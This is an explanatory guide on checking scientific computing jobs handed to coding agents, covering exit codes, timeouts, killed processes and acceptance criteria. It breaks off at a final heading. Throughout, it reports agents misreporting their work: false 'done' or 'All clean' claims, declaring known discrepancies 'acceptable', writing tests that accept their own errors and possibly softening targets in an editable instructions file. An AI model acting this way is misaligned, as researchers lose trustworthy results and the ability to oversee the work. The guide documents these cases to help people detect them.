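# Delegating data processing and scientific computation to coding agents: false confirmations and how to check the results

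## What it means for a delegated computation to be finished

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to write and run code, and acts on the output over many steps. Researchers now give these agents whole jobs, such as recalibrating an archive of measurements or translating an old simulation code into a modern language. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), a tutorial for academic laboratories, covers such jobs that can take days or weeks and may need a person only occasionally. In its main example, an agent spent a few days writing a numerical model of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang.

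When such a job ends, the researcher reads a message from the agent and often little else. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 work reports from real sessions with the records of those sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). The sessions came from software development, so the rate may be different for data analysis. Reports on data analysis can still misstate the work in the same ways, because these errors depend on how agents and computer processes operate.

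### The agent's loop

The model works inside a harness, the software that runs its commands, sets time limits and manages its history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request to run something, such as a shell command. The harness runs any requested command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, which can repeat hundreds of times for a single user request. The cycle stops when the model returns a final message instead of requesting another command. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

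The harness treats a job as finished when the model stops requesting commands. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives pseudocode for this loop that fits Codex, Claude Code and most other popular agents. The inner loop ends when the list of requested commands is empty, and the next line shows the model's response to the user without comparing it with the files on disk. The model may well have run its own checks before stopping, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists verification as one of three phases of the work, but the model chooses which checks that phase includes.

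The model has only text to tell it how a computation went, and the agent can filter out some of that text. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent ran a command that kept only the lines of a code checker's output containing "Checked". The remaining line showed that the checker had gone through 236 files. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

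Every model also has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process in one call. As a long session nears that limit, the harness replaces the history with a shorter summary, a step called compaction, and the agent continues from the summary. The model no longer receives anything the summary leaves out, which can include the fact that a run never finished.

### Processes, printed lines and saved files

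A process is a running program. It can write text to its standard output, a stream that normally goes to the terminal and that the harness captures for the model. When the process ends, it returns a number called its exit code. In Bash, a widely used command shell, the code lies between 0 and 255. GNU's *Exit Status* gives the convention that zero means success, any other value means failure, and values above 128 can mean that a signal from outside ended the process. A script that catches every error and continues to its last line returns zero even if its computation failed.

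A process's results remain after it ends only if it has written them to durable storage, such as a file or a database. Results saved this way are called persisted output. Printing and saving are separate instructions in a program, so a printed line that reads "file 17 done" shows only that the process reached the print instruction for file 17. The result may still be only in memory, in which case it is lost if the process stops before the next save.

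A hypothetical example shows how much these signals can differ. A research group asks a coding agent to run a script that applies a new calibration to 1,200 files of sensor readings. The script processes the files in order, prints a line for each, and writes its results in batches of 100. The output folder already holds 1,200 results from yesterday's run, which used the old calibration, and each new result replaces the old one of the same name. Just after the script prints line 840, something outside the process kills it.

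| Files | Line printed today? | What the folder holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1–800 | Yes | Today's result |
| 801–840 | Yes | Yesterday's result; today's existed only in memory |
| 841–1,200 | No | Yesterday's result |

A reader of the last printed line would conclude that 840 files are ready, but the folder contains 1,200, exactly the number the group asked for. Only 800 of those are usable. The other 400 are stale results, outputs from an earlier run (or from earlier code or inputs) that a reader can mistake for current ones.

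### False confirmation

Suppose the agent lists the folder, counts 1,200 files and reports that the recalibration is complete when it is not. This is a false confirmation, which means a report that a step succeeded when it did not, whether or not the agent intended to mislead. It can be identified by comparing the report with the state of the work.

The killed process is, by itself, an ordinary error. If the agent had written that the run died after line 840 and that it could not complete the job, this would have been a declared failure. The group would have lost some hours, but no old calibration would have entered its analysis. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) makes the same distinction between "false success" and "honest failure". Using text patterns, Advani classified 616 of 1,730 failed runs by customer-service agents as false successes, 753 as honest failures,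 and 361 as ambiguous.

Advani also examined agents that write code to operate simulated everyday apps and that record "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop. Two of the four agent designs recorded "success" every time they finished, so the status did not show whether the task had succeeded. In the other two, 75.8% of the failed runs with a recorded status were marked "success". Those runs used models as old as GPT-4o, so the percentage is a poor guide to current models. Recording "success" regardless of the outcome is a design fault that a newer model alone would not fix.

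One report can contain both a declared failure and a false confirmation. "840 of 1,200 files are done, 360 remain" sounds candid, but 40 of the 840 files still have the old calibration. If the group restarts the script at file 841, those 40 will never be updated.

Researchers use slightly different definitions, which affects how their numbers should be read. Yang and colleagues count unsupported claims along with false ones, and they note that an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. For example, if an agent reports that all 1,200 results are present without checking, and they are, it has made an unsupported claim but not a false confirmation. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) use a narrower test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. An agent "overclaims" when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that the evidence in its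 own context contradicts, regardless of the quality of the delivered work.

Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five file-review tasks, each small enough to fit in the models' context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, it explicitly claimed a complete review, and in a further 27.5% it did not mention the gap. They classify both as misleading. Only the explicit claims are false confirmations in the strict sense, though a reader who isn't told about the gap will probably also assume the review was complete.

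Deliberate deception is a stronger charge, because it requires evidence that the model registered the failure and reported success in order to mislead. Session records seldom provide that evidence. In the sensor example, the same false sentence could come from an agent that counted files without checking their dates, or from one whose compacted history had lost the kill notice. Training could also be a cause, since Yang and colleagues point out that current reward signals may favour responses that sound complete. Smyth and colleagues put no pressure on their agents to lie. Their results do rule out missing evidence as an explanation, because the contradicting evidence was already in the agent's own record, but text can be in a context window without influencing the final message.

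Anthropic's tutorial describes agents that finish part of a long task and then find an excuse to stop. It recommends a loop that sends the agent back and asks whether it is really done, and it reports that the agent will then admit that the work falls short. This is slight evidence that the false confirmations are innocent, since a system trying to conceal unfinished work would presumably not admit it so easily. But this is one practitioner's experience, and asking again is a weak safeguard if the relevant fact is no longer in the agent's history.

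### Five claims inside the word "done"

A researcher who accepts the message "done" usually takes it to cover all of the following:

1. The process ended normally.
2. Every expected output is in storage.
3. The outputs come from this run and from the current code and inputs.
4. The values are correct.
5. The report agrees with the files.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails, so evidence for one cannot stand in for evidence for another.

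A process can end normally and still leave outputs missing. If the sensor script skips unreadable files, it can write 1,188 results to an empty folder and return zero. Yang and colleagues describe a similar case in software development. An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a branch in the main repository, while the pull request that the user cared about tracked a different branch in a contributor's copy. Every operation had succeeded, but the pull request still didn't contain the work. Overstated completeness was the most common of the eleven types of claim in their sample, accounting for 110 of 339. The sample includes only claims that a user challenged and the agent then conceded, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

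A run can also end abnormally after producing all its results. If the kill comes after the last batch, while the script is drawing a summary plot, all 1,200 results are good but the exit code signals failure. An abnormal ending is a reason to inspect the outputs, but it doesn't show whether they are good.

Outputs can be complete but have the wrong origin, as in the constructed example, where the folder is full but a third of the files are from yesterday. Checking for fresh dates would not be enough. A script that runs to the end today but loads the old calibration table from a cache writes 1,200 new files with yesterday's numbers in them. The claim that the computation is finished therefore has to cover the code and inputs as well as the run. In another of the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent pushed a fix and reported the production service "deployed and healthy". The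 health result was real, but it was for an older version, because the old process was still running and the new build had not started.

Suppose every file comes from today's run with today's calibration table, and the script adds an offset that it should subtract. The process, the folder and the origin of the files are all in order, but all 1,200 values are wrong. Counting the files and checking their dates won't reveal the error. The group needs a test oracle, an independent source of correct answers to compare the results against. In the cosmology project, the agent's oracle was CLASS, an established program for the same calculation. According to the tutorial, this mattered because a subtle error in one module can silently shift a quantity that later modules depend on, and the agent made mistakes that would be obvious to a cosmologist. In 1,750 runs on 50 tasks reported by Jarmak (2026)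 in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, one of four models submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved the task in 44% of them.

Finally, an agent can produce correct files but describe them incorrectly in its report. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that created four new to-do files beside six existing ones and reported that the number pending had gone from 6 to 14, when the folder held 10. The wrong count had also gone into the project's status file, so the agent had to correct both that file and its message. Similarly, the sensor group might receive correct results with a message that misstates the average correction, and someone might then copy that figure into a paper. Some claims can't be checked from the output folder, such as a claim that the agent compared every result with a reference station. To test those, the group has to check the session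 record, where the harness stores the commands and what they returned.

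## Preparing a job for an agent: scope, acceptance criteria and a trial run

To check a finished job, a researcher needs something to compare it with, such as a list of expected outputs or a few known correct answers. These are easier to prepare before the run, because afterwards the agent's results may be the only ones available and any plausible value can be mistaken for the expected one. The researcher therefore has to settle in advance which steps to hand over, what counts as finished, which reference answers exist, what the agent may change, and what it should do when it is stuck.

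Three detailed accounts of delegated scientific computing date from 2026. Two come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the tools, and the third from a group of molecular simulation researchers. They are good evidence of what can go wrong and what people did about it, but none of them measures how often agents fail, so a laboratory can't use them to estimate how likely its own job is to fail.

### Which steps to hand over

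*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026), a later version of Anthropic's tutorial, gives three examples of work that suits a long run: reimplementing a numerical solver, converting old Fortran software to a modern language, and debugging a large codebase against a reference implementation. In each case, an older program usually produces the right answers already, so anyone can check the new one by running both on the same inputs.

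The recalibration of 1,200 sensor files, the hypothetical job from the previous section, lacks this advantage because no program yet produces the newly calibrated values, so the group will have to work out some of them independently. It is still a reasonable job to delegate, since the rule for each file is fixed and a person can verify individual results by hand. Deciding which readings are faulty is less suitable for delegation. The right answer depends on knowledge of the instrument, and if an agent excludes too many readings, the result will look tidy and the group will have nothing to check it against.

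*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) advises splitting a project into steps with identifiable dependencies, so that no step relies on unverified data. In one example, a script in step 2 creates a file that step 8 uses. An agent later modifies the script without alerting the researcher, which leaves the result of step 8 out of date. A group that records these dependencies can require every downstream step to be reopened when a step changes.

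### Instructions for a run of several days

Mishra-Sharma, who had only a general familiarity with the science, tried the approach on the cosmology program described earlier. The agent worked on a cluster that uses Slurm, a scheduler that allots machine time to jobs. The tutorial's example script requests a graphics processor for 48 hours and opens the agent inside tmux, which keeps a terminal session alive after the user disconnects.

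The project's instructions go in a file named CLAUDE.md, which stays in the model's context. For the solver, the instructions specified every feature of CLASS, the reference program, and agreement with it to within 0.1% on the main scientific outputs. Mishra-Sharma chose 0.1% because CLASS and CAMB, the two standard programs for this calculation, typically agree to about that level. This is a sensible way to set a tolerance, since a tighter one would require the new program to reproduce details on which the standard programs differ.

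The agent keeps lab notes in another file, CHANGELOG.md, where it records its current status, completed tasks, accuracy at checkpoints, known limitations, and which approaches failed and why. Without a record of failed approaches, the agent tries them again in later sessions. In the earlier version of its tutorial, Anthropic also recommends that the agent start each new session by reading the status and next steps before writing code. The solver project needed this because the agent did not run continuously and was restarted several times.

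The rules for saving work use Git, which keeps a history of the code. After every meaningful unit of work, the agent commits its changes (saves them to that history) and uploads them. It runs the tests before each commit and never commits code that breaks a previously passing test. If the machine allocation runs out mid-session, everything up to the last upload survives.

After a few days, the solver agreed with CLASS to within 1% across its outputs. The target in the instructions was 0.1%, and Mishra-Sharma says the solver is not production-grade because in some regimes it does not match CLASS acceptably. For a while, the agent also compared the two programs at only one set of cosmological parameters, so it could not have noticed errors that appear only at other settings. CLASS could have supplied reference values for those settings. An acceptance criterion should therefore name the inputs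 to test as well as the tolerance.

The tutorial's loop, which sends the agent back to work up to 20 times or until it writes "DONE", has a related weakness. The prompt mentions 0.1% accuracy, but the agent decides whether the solver has reached it. The agent can also edit CLAUDE.md as it works, which is useful for recording what it has learned but would also let it soften a target. It is safer to keep the criteria in a file the agent can't write to and have a separate program compute the accuracy.

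### Reference answers in eight projects

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, collects eight case studies, mostly from computational biology. According to OpenAI's accompanying 2026 announcement of the same title, five projects used Codex alone and three combined it with Claude Code. The contributors wrote up their own projects after finishing them, so groups that gave up are mostly absent. OpenAI did not independently reproduce every result.

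| Project | Work for the agent | How contributors checked it | Problem they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHCflurry | Move an immunology model to a different neural-network library | Compared predictions for 315 test combinations with the old version's | Different default settings caused small numerical discrepancies |
| rustar-aligner | Rewrite STAR, a program that maps RNA sequences to a genome | Compared output with STAR's, read by read | Progress stalled at about 90% agreement |
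| RustQC | Merge 15 quality-control tools into one | Compared outputs with the original tools' on real data | Agent called known discrepancies acceptable |
| HelixForge | Rebuild a tool that inserts known mutations into sequencing data | Ran old and new tools with the same inputs and random seeds | Mishandled overlapping edits gave plausible but wrong genomes |
| hifiasm | Speed up a genome assembler | Required the same read ordering as the original on held-out data | Early proposals suited only the small development dataset |
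| cyvcf2 | Modernise how a library is built and released | Ran existing tests; people and other agents reviewed the code | Reviewers found several small checks to add |
| bayesm | Rewrite and extend a statistics package | Compared averages with the original's, then ran calibration tests | Both extensions were defective at first |
| HI.SIM | Speed up a simulator of DNA sequencing | Required byte-identical output | None from the agent |

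In every project except HI.SIM, people decided whether the work was finished, because the agents' own assessments weren't reliable. The RustQC case shows why a tolerance for numerical differences has to be set before the run starts. The agent was nearly always aware that its output differed numerically from the original's, but it drifted from its instructions and declared the differences "scientifically valid" or "acceptable". If a separate program applies a preset tolerance, the agent doesn't decide which differences are acceptable.

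Choosing which quantities to compare is harder. The rustar-aligner team compared five output fields on 10,000 yeast reads and found more than 99.8% agreement. Trials inside a complete analysis pipeline then exposed further errors, including an offset in the quality scores, which were not among the five fields. The offset doubled the reported average quality. A single summary figure can also hide errors. The first version of one bayesm extension produced predictions that had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, yet 11 of its 14 coefficients fell outside the agreed tolerance. At a minimum, the criteria should cover every quantity that a later step will use.

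Acceptance criteria can also be wrong. In HelixForge, an audit of the output raised a false alarm because of how it sampled the data, and the agent then changed the program, which had been correct. The agent should be instructed to stop and report when a check looks mistaken, so that a person decides whether to change the check or the code.

A rule against breaking passing tests, like the one in Mishra-Sharma's instructions, can also block repairs. When rustar-aligner stalled, several bugs overlapped, so fixing any one made some test fail, and the agent kept reverting its repairs. It got past this only after the team accepted temporary test failures and let it modify a copy of STAR to trace individual reads through both programs. For a difficult rewrite, it seems better to allow broken tests while the agent is working and require all of them to pass at acceptance. A simple batch job should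 rarely need this exception.

### What people supplied on a supercomputer

The molecular simulation researchers worked mainly on Frontier, a supercomputer at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility. They used Codex and Claude Code to install simulation software, launch training runs and turn theoretical ideas into numerical tests. Installing software on Frontier is difficult because it has its own combination of processors, compilers and libraries. With Claude Code, the group produced the configuration for a large chemistry package in 10 to 20 minutes, which takes an experienced user one or two hours.

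The prompt told the agent to check the configuration file, but that check can't reveal compilation errors. During the build, a numerical library failed to compile because the package manager mishandled software that was already loaded, and finding the cause took extensive debugging. Short runs were more informative. In seven test cases that spread a training job over two to eight processors, one launch method worked every time and two others failed every time. A later run finished training but reached its 20-minute limit during post-processing, so the time limit has to allow for the steps after the main computation.

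People supplied the scientific goals, the relevant literature, existing code and repeated corrections. They also had to judge how coarsely to represent an RNA molecule, because an overly simple model omits features that affect how the molecule behaves in water. The group estimated that agents sped up some of the theoretical work more than 1,000-fold, but it made no controlled comparison, and the RNA work had reached only intermediate milestones. The RNA work alone produced about 94,000 files, too many for anyone to read. Checking is manageable if people agree in advance on the few outputs that matter.

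### Acceptance criteria for the 1,200 files

The sensor group can put its criteria on one page. The numbers below are illustrative.

| To settle | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Expected outputs | One result for each input, in a new, empty folder; each result carries this run's identifier and the version of the calibration table |
| Correct values | Every trial result matches its known answer to within the sensor's stated precision |
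| Permitted failures | At most 12 unreadable files, each listed with its error message; results and listed failures add up to 1,200 |
| What the agent may change | The script and the new folder; it can only read the raw data, calibration table and criteria |
| When to stop and report | More than 12 failures, three unsuccessful attempts at the same problem, or a criterion that seems wrong |
| Budget | 14 hours of computing, $50 of model use and two restarts |

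A run identifier is a unique label for one run. Using it with an output folder that starts empty prevents old results from being mistaken for new ones. A manifest lists the expected outputs so that a program can check whether any are missing from the folder.

Allowing some failures is better than demanding exactly 1,200 results. If five raw files are corrupt, the agent can meet that demand only by inventing five results. The allowance lets it report those failures and still meet the criteria, while the limit of 12 prevents a widespread fault from being accepted as a few exceptions. The script also has to fail visibly. The HelixForge team made its pipeline stop with a clear error whenever it could not handle an edit safely, and the lead contributor to RustQC had to push the agent to make errors "fail loudly".

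File permissions or an isolated environment should enforce the limits on what the agent may change, because an agent told in writing to leave the raw data alone can still overwrite it. Barnes recommends giving an agent access only to the files it needs and none to critical files or machines.

Where possible, the acceptance criteria should be written as a program as well as in prose. In *Rules to Tools*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repair faulty scientific programs. Every agent received a written description of the checks, and half also received a ready-made command that ran them. Across 15 tasks, the agents with only the description fully repaired the program in 26 of 30 runs, and those with the command did so in 29 of 30. In a separate set of 12 tasks, each group succeeded in 13 of 24 runs. The ready-made checks therefore gave the agents a small advantage at best, but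 they are still worth writing because the researcher can run them on the finished work without relying on the agent's account.

The group should write this program before the agent starts. Rule 6 of *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) covers test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code. An agent that writes both may write tests that accept its mistakes. This happened in svb, a data-compression library in the OpenAI collection, where the agent's tests passed and looked plausible but were not valid.

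The checks themselves need a trial, because checks that catch anticipated errors can still miss most real ones. Ning and colleagues tested the checks for seven of their tasks. The checks passed every program known to be correct and caught all seven planted faults, but they flagged only one of the seven starting programs with real faults.

The budget needs a rule for what happens when it runs out. In their experiments, Ning and colleagues counted the version of the program that existed at that point as the agent's submission. That suits a benchmark, where an independent grader examines every submission. In the sensor job, it could make a half-finished folder look like a result, so running out of time or money should be declared a failure.

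### Choosing the trial files

A trial on a few files shows whether the method works before the group pays for the full run. An error that affects every file, such as the reversed offset described earlier, shows up in a single file with a known answer. Random sampling is much less likely to catch rare faults. When a fault affects a fraction *p* of the files, a random sample of *n* files misses it with a probability of about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 12 of the 1,200 files had a fault, a random trial of 12 files would miss it about 89% of the time. The group would have to draw 264 files for a 95% chance of including at least one affected file.

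Choosing the files most likely to cause trouble is more efficient. The group might take one from each type of sensor, the shortest and the longest, one with a gap in its readings, and some with values at either end of the calibrated range. One of the 12 files should be corrupt, so that a correct report has to declare a failure. Someone in the group then calculates the expected results for the other 11 from the written calibration formula, without using the agent's script.

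The agent should see only some of those answers. In the hifiasm project, early proposals fixed the size of data structures to fit the small development dataset, and the contributor judged the final candidates on separate, larger datasets. If the sensor group withholds five answers, it can tell whether the script works on files the agent did not tune it for.

A small trial can also skip the parts of the script that matter most. This script saves its results in batches of 100, so 11 results would never fill a batch. With the batch size set to 5, the trial produces two full batches and one leftover result, which shows whether the script saves an incomplete final batch. The group can then repeat the trial and kill the process halfway to see whether the agent reports the interruption.

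The trial also shows roughly how long the full job will take. If 12 files take six minutes, 1,200 will take about ten hours. Under an eight-hour limit, the scheduler would kill the job at around file 960. The 14 hours in the budget leave room for slower files and for the final checks.

Some faults will appear only in the full run. The RustQC contributors found many edge cases only at realistic data volumes. The sensor group can use the first 200 files of the real run as a further trial, at the normal batch size, and have the script pause after them until someone has inspected the results.

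### Close supervision or a long unattended run

The strongest evidence for watching each step comes from svb, where the agent repeatedly tried to substitute simplified methods that were wrong. The tests missed them, but the developer caught them by reading the code at every iteration. Supervision by someone who knows the field also saves time. Mishra-Sharma, who checked the solver's progress from a phone, reports that the agent could spend hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted instantly.

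Some projects went well with very little supervision. HI.SIM needed almost no human involvement after the first prompt, and aggregate runtime fell by 31% with byte-identical output. The basic rewrite of bayesm needed little instruction beyond "continue" and took less than five hours of an engineer's time. In both cases, comparison with the original program was enough to show whether the new one was correct. The bayesm extensions could also be compared with existing methods, but those comparisons did not resolve important design choices, and both extensions had serious defects that only further testing revealed.

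This suggests that a job's need for supervision depends more on how completely the group can check the output than on how long the job runs. For example, a ten-hour batch with a precise rule and a good set of known answers can run unattended overnight, while a one-hour analysis that depends on scientific judgement may need someone present throughout.

Better models may make this kind of migration more feasible. One MHCflurry contributor abandoned an attempt at the same migration in early 2025 and later attributed the failure mainly to the models of the time. The 2026 attempt succeeded, although a person still had to do a lot of questioning and checking.

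Watching every command also has limits. A person who approves hundreds of routine steps will probably stop reading them carefully, and on a cluster much of the work happens while a job waits in a queue. For the sensor job, the group's attention is most useful during the trial, at the pause after 200 files and at the final acceptance. The agent can work alone between those points, as long as it can't alter the raw data or the criteria.

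## Running the job: timeouts, killed processes and exit codes

Between a person's checks, the agent has to work out from exit codes and captured text whether the job is still running, has finished or has died, but both can mislead. The exit code may come from a program other than the one doing the calculation, and a command that has "timed out" may still be running.

### What happens at a time limit

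Several programs can limit the same job. The agent can set a limit on a command, the harness has limits of its own, and on a cluster the scheduler ends any job that outlasts its allotted time. GNU `timeout`, a standard Linux program, shows the usual sequence. Suppose the agent starts the recalibration like this:

```bash
timeout -k 30s 8h python -u recalibrate.py
```

1. After eight hours, `timeout` sends the process SIGTERM (signal 15), a request to end.
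2. If the script has a handler for SIGTERM, it can save the results it holds in memory before it exits. Without a handler, the process ends at once, and Python skips any clean-up code.
3. If the process still exists 30 seconds later, `timeout` sends SIGKILL (signal 9). No program can catch this signal, so everything that exists only in memory is lost.
4. `timeout` returns 124 if SIGTERM was enough and 137 if it had to use SIGKILL. The harness gives the model this number and whatever output it captured.

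A SIGTERM handler can cause a false confirmation. If it saves the partial results and then calls Python's `sys.exit()` with no argument, the script returns zero, as if it had finished. GNU `timeout` would still return 124, but other programs that send SIGTERM may pass the zero on. The handler should end with something like `sys.exit(143)` instead.

Slurm, the cluster scheduler, also sends SIGTERM first and SIGKILL after a delay, by default 30 seconds. If a script needs longer to save, the line `#SBATCH --signal=TERM@300` tells Slurm to send SIGTERM about five minutes before the time limit, provided the job file launches the script with `srun`.

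The output captured from a command often doesn't show what happened. In an example from CLI Agent Spec's *Timeouts & Hanging Processes*, a guide to designing command-line tools for agents, an import prints a line for each of three rows and then hangs on the fourth. An agent that receives only those three lines can't tell whether the import succeeded. The guide suggests a Python wrapper that stops a command after 30 seconds and tries to parse the last line of its output as JSON. If the line parses, the wrapper returns it without reporting the timeout. A script that prints `{"ok": true, "file": 840}` to show its progress would then appear to have succeeded.

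### Signals and exit codes

When a signal ends a process, the shell reports 128 plus the signal's number. SIGTERM therefore gives 128 + 15 = 143, and SIGKILL gives 128 + 9 = 137.

| Code | Usual meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The command reported success | Which program returned the zero |
| 1 | An ordinary error | The error message |
| 124 | GNU `timeout` reached its limit | How much the script saved |
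| 137 | SIGKILL ended the process | Memory use, then time limits |
| 143 | SIGTERM ended the process | Time limits, a cancelled job or a closed session |

The rule is a shell convention, and other programs report the same event differently. Python's `subprocess` module reports a return code of −9 for a child process killed by SIGKILL. If a wrapper script passes that number to `sys.exit`, the shell shows 247, which matches no entry in the table.

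Running out of memory is a common cause of exit code 137. When a Linux machine runs out, the kernel (the core of the operating system) picks a process and sends it SIGKILL. The usual signs are the word "Killed" in the terminal, a log that breaks off without a Python error message, and a line in the kernel log that begins "Out of memory: Killed process". In Slurm's records, the job's state is normally `OUT_OF_MEMORY`. The exit code alone doesn't prove that memory ran out, because a script that reaches its time limit and doesn't stop when asked also gets SIGKILL.

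Sometimes the explanation for a failed job is in a file that the agent has no obvious reason to open. *Your Run Has Missing Files* is a help page for jobs that end without producing a tree on CIPRES, a computing service for evolutionary trees. If the program's own output contains no obvious error, CIPRES directs users to a separate scheduler file, which contains a message ending in "DUE TO TIME LIMIT" if the job ran out of time.

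### Failed runs that return zero

Agents have a good reason to shorten long logs, which take up space in the context window. A common way to do it is a pipe:

```bash
python -u recalibrate.py | tail -n 20
```

The shell returns the exit code of the last command in the pipe, in this case `tail`. If the kernel kills Python after line 840, `tail` still prints lines 821 to 840 and returns zero, so the agent sees normal progress and a success code. The setting `set -o pipefail` corrects this by making the pipe return a failure if any command in it fails. It can also raise false alarms. For example, `head` closes the pipe once it has enough lines, and the program feeding it may then end with an error.

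Python code can hide an error just as easily:

```python
try:
    recalibrate_all()
except Exception as error:
    print("warning:", error)
```

Adding `raise` after the print statement makes the script exit with an error. A wrapper that starts another program with `subprocess.run` has the same fault unless the call includes `check=True`, because by default Python carries on after the other program fails.

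On a cluster, `sbatch job.sh` returns zero as soon as Slurm accepts the job, which may then wait in the queue for hours. An agent might also poll `squeue`, which lists waiting and running jobs, and report success once the job leaves the list, but failed jobs leave it too. Even the state `COMPLETED` in Slurm's records means only that the job file returned zero, and a job file normally returns the exit code of its last command. If that command is `echo finished`, Slurm will record a crashed calculation as completed.

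The agent program can also return zero when its task is unfinished. *The pipeline that succeeded without doing the work* describes a case at ConnectOnion, which makes software for building agents. Four agent jobs were set to run in sequence overnight. The first reached its step limit and printed "Task incomplete", but its process returned zero, so the shell started the other three. ConnectOnion then changed the software to return a non-zero code when an agent reaches its limit, and to record whether the agent stopped naturally, hit its limit or met an error. These changes show when an agent has run out of steps, but a "natural" stop means only that the model ended the run, so the task may still be incomplete.

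Larger harnesses have had similar bugs. In Claude Code, when a subagent (a helper agent that the main agent starts) hit an API error such as a usage limit, the main agent could receive the error as a successful result. Anthropic's release notes list a fix for this.

Buffering can leave the log ahead of the data on disk, as in the sensor job, or behind it. When its output goes to a pipe or a file, Python holds printed text in a buffer, often of about 8 kilobytes, and killing the process destroys any text still in the buffer. With lines like "file 840 done", the captured log might stop near line 590 even though 800 results were on disk. The `-u` option in the commands above makes Python pass printed text on immediately, but it has no effect on data files, which need their own save instructions.

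### Finished jobs that look failed or unfinished

Nextflow, a program that runs multi-step scientific analyses, can make the opposite error and report a completed job as failed. Asher's *Jobs marked as failed by nextflow but slurm exit code 0* describes a job that Nextflow reported as terminated, probably by an external system. The outputs were in the working folder, the recorded exit code was zero, and Slurm listed the job as completed. A second user had the same problem and found that Nextflow accepted the jobs as finished when they resumed the analysis. Neither established the cause, but a delay in the shared file system may have kept Nextflow from reading the exit code in time.

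An agent that trusts such a failure message may delete good results or spend hours repeating the work. It should first compare the message with Slurm's records and the output folder.

Two users of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, describe finished commands that the harness kept listing as running. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, the agent kept checking such a command until the user cancelled it. In *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, a test run had already printed "49 passed" in the terminal, but the harness never marked the task as finished. Because the harness's status can be wrong, an agent needs some evidence of completion that is independent of the harness.

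### Current limits in Claude Code and Codex

In Claude Code, shell commands have a default time limit of two minutes, which the model can extend to a maximum of ten. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, a command that reaches its limit normally keeps running, because Claude Code moves it to the background. The model then receives the message "Command did not complete within its 120s timeout and was moved to the background", along with a task number and the location of the output file. If the model treats the command as dead, it may start a second copy, and both copies will write to the same folder.

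Claude Code does stop some commands at the time limit, including any command that starts with `sleep` or runs Git, and compound commands that it can't fully break down into simple ones. The last group includes commands ending in `exit "${PIPESTATUS[0]}"`, a standard way to recover the exit code that a pipe hides. Adding this ending therefore makes Claude Code kill a slow command that it would otherwise have kept running. Putting the commands in a script file and running `bash job.sh` should avoid the problem.

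How long a background command survives depends on how it started:

| Where the command started | When Claude Code ends it |
|---|---|
| Main conversation or a background subagent, interactive session | Not at the final response; the command keeps running |
| Foreground subagent | When that subagent gives its final response |
| Unattended run with `claude -p` | About five seconds after the final result, once the input has closed |

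The last row matters most for delegated science. In an unattended run, an agent could start a ten-hour calculation in the background, report that it is under way and finish its turn. Claude Code would end the calculation about five seconds later. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code does wait for background subagents, but by default it stops after ten minutes of idle waiting and discards their partial results.

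If someone stops an unattended run with SIGTERM, Claude Code also ends the running shell command, records it as killed and exits with code 143. A later summary of the session may still leave out that the command was killed.

Users on Linux can cap the memory available to commands, but if the kernel kills a command for exceeding the cap, the result the model receives doesn't show this. When a command returns zero after printing more than about 30,000 characters, the model gets only a short preview from the start and the location of the full log, so it has to open the log to see an error near the end.

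Users can raise the time limits through settings, but they should test the new value. Anthropic's *Environment variables* warns that in versions before 2.1.211, writing a timeout as `1e6` could silently set it to 1.

OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* defines the Codex setting `background_terminal_max_timeout` as the longest wait for new output in a single check on a background terminal. The default is five minutes. Despite its name, the setting doesn't limit how long a command may run. A calculation that is running normally but prints nothing for five minutes can therefore produce an empty response, which the agent shouldn't read as a failure or as the end of the job.

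Codex can also assign each row of a task table to a separate agent, with a default limit of 30 minutes per row. According to *CSV Batch Processing with spawn_agents_on_csv* (2026), each agent must submit a result exactly once, and Codex marks a row as failed if its agent exits without doing so. OpenAI says the exported table includes a status and the last error for every row. Marking a row as failed when its agent submits nothing is a sensible default, although an agent can still submit a wrong result. The sensor group would have to raise the time limit, because a row covering 100 files takes 50 minutes at 30 seconds per file.

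### What individual bug reports can show

Some users have reported that Claude Code ends background commands much earlier than they expected. GitHub user rysweet's *bug* (issue 2909) describes a long multi-step process that died after about ten minutes with exit code 144. Aident's *Claude Code Background Task Dies at 30 Minutes?* relays Claude Code issue 84981, in which a macOS user recorded two SIGTERM signals exactly 1,800 seconds apart and also saw code 144.

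The second report is stronger. An interval of exactly 30 minutes suggests a timer, since a lack of memory would be unlikely to end processes so regularly, but it doesn't show which program contained the timer. Aident notes that the issue is still open and the cause unconfirmed. The first report equates 144 with SIGTERM, but under the shell's rule SIGTERM gives 143. The harness may assign the code 144, and the number alone isn't enough to identify the signal that ended the process.

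Reports like these describe what happened to one user, on one version and one system. They can't show how often it happens, because nobody counts the background jobs that ended normally, and an update may since have fixed the fault. They are still a good reason for the group to run a test, in which the agent starts a harmless script that writes the time to a file every minute for an hour and the group checks when the entries stop. For a job of several hours, it is safer to follow Aident's advice and use a supervisor started outside Claude Code, a role Slurm already fills on a cluster.

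### A job file that records its own completion

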